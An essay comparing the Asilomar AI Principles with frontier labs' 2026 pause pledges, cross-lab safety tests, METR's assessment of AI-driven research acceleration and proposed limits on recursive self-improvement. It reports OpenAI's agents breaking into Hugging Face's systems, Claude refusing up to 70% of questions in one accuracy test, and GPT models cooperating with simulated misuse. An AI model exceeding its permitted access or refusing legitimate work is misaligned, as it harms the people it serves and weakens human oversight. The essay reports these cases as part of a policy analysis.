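In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was developing. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a careful laboratory that stops alone hands the lead to a less careful one. But under such a rule, laboratories that are behind never pause, and the leader pauses only if it is far ahead. In November Amodei wrote that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

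The companies also cooperated. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than Claude did. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, apparently to avoid wrong answers.

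This is close to what the participants at Asilomar had in mind, because each company could learn of faults its own tests had missed. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not delay a release, and neither company had promised to repeat them.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system through which laboratories in several countries could slow or pause AI development together and verify that the others had done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It rejected pausing alone, arguing that this would only change who leads.

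### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies made a similar request. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatories from these companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The signatories include John Schulman of Thinking Machines; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wanted the option to slow down, which they thought the world lacked, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Asilomar Principles had left cooperation to the teams developing AI and made no request of any government.

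Pachocki went further in September, calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two main reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. And in July OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes his plan, which was narrower than a moratorium:

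1. Outside evaluators work inside each laboratory with access like an employee's.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked development.
3. Governments extend the coordination to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reported that the company offered the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span.

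The endorsements were narrower than the headline suggests. Musk's three-word endorsement did not commit xAI to anything. Amodei wanted an exemption from competition law, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Altman wrote that the companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* In the same article, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed outside auditors but warned against leaving control of AI to a few organisations. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised President Trump on AI, questioned Amodei's motives.

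Amodei also explained why he thought the slowdown was justified now but not in 2023, when Musk signed the earlier letter. He said the 2023 models could not act as coherent agents in the world and had little ability to deceive or carry out cyberattacks. This reasoning is consistent with principle 21, under which efforts to mitigate a risk should match its expected impact. It also means that a laboratory decides for itself when the danger is large enough to slow down.

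The race continued after the pledges. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. In November its Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of model quality, and PYMNTS wrote in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that the frontier had "changed hands again this week". Late that month OpenAI published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI asked others to do the same and proposed the measure as a tool for pacing AI development.

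On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called the delay "very substantial" and said no incident had caused it. A six-week delay would cut a laboratory's three-month lead by about half if its rivals kept going.

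Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before its shares went on sale. The author still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The objection is fair, but embedded evaluators could check such a date if their contract let them publish what they saw.

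### How much AI research AI now does

In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying that this would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", and that current AI can't do it but may be able to in the near future. The laboratories now have a partial version, in which people choose the goals and AI does a growing share of the work.

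In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads". Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be too high if those models overrate Claude. The figure also doesn't show that Claude produced 26% of the progress, because the work it leads may be easier or less important than the rest.

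OpenAI used a different measure in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. The company reported that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of agent work on a bad idea count as much as eight hours on a good one.

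OpenAI also reported that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and takes no payment from the companies. Anthropic gave it internal data and access to staff for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

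Staff who used the most capable internal model said that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own speed. But it could be roughly right even though overall progress had only doubled. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other half at all. Then:

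overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

The half of the work that AI can't yet do now takes up nearly all the time. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic had already run into it when human review of Claude's code became the bottleneck. The estimate would rise sharply if AI learned to do that half too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but it discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the details would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

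In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that naively extrapolating from METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also listed reasons it might not happen, including bottlenecks nobody has seen yet.

Whether principle 22 already applies depends on the words "designed to". Nobody designed Claude to rewrite itself, and a company could argue that its researchers improve the model and only use it as a tool. That argument is harder for OpenAI to make, because it plans a system that will do AI research and enable "iterative improvements". On speed, the principle requires only that the quality of the systems "could" increase rapidly, and a doubled rate of progress is some evidence that it could.

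### What strict measures would require

The participants at Asilomar did not define "strict". A reasonable test is whether a measure applies to self-improvement itself, stops the company from doing something it wants to do, and can be checked by an outsider. The 2026 measures meet these conditions to varying degrees.

| Measure | Aimed at self-improvement | What it stops | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
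| Anthropic's AI research threshold | Yes | No general pledge to pause since February | Anthropic, with reviews by METR |
| OpenAI's pauses | No, at its agents' security | Some training, for weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay | Partly | Pretraining of one model | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Yes | Capability research with a new model | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes | The same for 60 to 90 days, at every frontier laboratory | A government agency |
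| White House accord | No specific limit reported | Nothing reported | Outside auditors |

Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November the company published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than its current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both can be true because one judgement is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

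METR's estimate doesn't show whether the pace had already doubled, because its interval includes 2. It is also unclear how much of the speed-up to count. If AI caused 60% of the extra progress, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old one.

In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and badly framed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that the report's public version understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development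 amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access and letting it publish these criticisms.

OpenAI set its threshold much higher than Anthropic's. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the "Critical" level for self-improvement included a model that produced a new generation in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI promised to halt development at that point until it had suitable safeguards.

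OpenAI's actual pauses had other causes. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In September, after further trouble with its agents, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. By late November it had released two new ones, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

OpenAI's own data show how little restricting one model can slow a laboratory. On 7 August it limited work on Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models previously had about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Even so, the restriction may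 well have made Astra safer.

The 14-day rule is the only measure in force that directly slows the self-improvement loop. Anthropic bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from research on future models for two weeks, except for safety work. Amodei compared the proposed law to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If every new generation must wait before it helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. The 14-day rule would hardly matter unless AI development became much faster, but the 90-day version could matter fairly soon. Even a strict rule would not set the speed of progress, because older models could keep working during the wait and each generation could be a bigger step.

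Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to the proposal, arguing that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also thought such rules would let the established laboratories shut out newcomers. A waiting period for frontier models only would not directly affect most newcomers, but his first point also applies to principle 22, since its drafters never considered who should oversee the people in control.

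The White House accord, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is weaker. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Companies had never signed the Asilomar list, so their participation is progress. But no court can enforce the accord, and a company could comply fully while its models did all of its research.

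### Did the principles cause any of this?

The 2026 measures resemble principles 5 and 22, but the companies gave other reasons for them. OpenAI and Amodei both cited the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also cited Astra's hacking abilities, and Amodei cited the speed of progress. Neither OpenAI's account of its research nor the employees' statement mentions Asilomar.

California's 2018 resolution reprints all 23 principles, according to the text on LegiScan, but creates no duties. The Future of Life Institute quoted principle 20 in its 2023 letter, a campaign document that the laboratories did not follow. No company policy or binding law has been found that gives the principles as its reason, though a thorough search of company policies might find one.

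Signing doesn't seem to predict conduct either. Musk signed, and his company released Grok 4 without a safety report. The strictest rule on self-improvement comes from Anthropic, whose chief executive may not have signed. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers so few laboratories. A company's size, money and position in the race probably affect its conduct more than whether its leader signed.

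An indirect influence is more plausible. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all attended the conference, which by Scott Alexander's account made it respectable for AI researchers to worry about safety. Some of them may have taken that attitude into their companies. But Amodei had worked on AI safety before 2017, and the idea of controlling self-improving machines is also older than that, so it is hard to say what any of them would have done differently without the conference.
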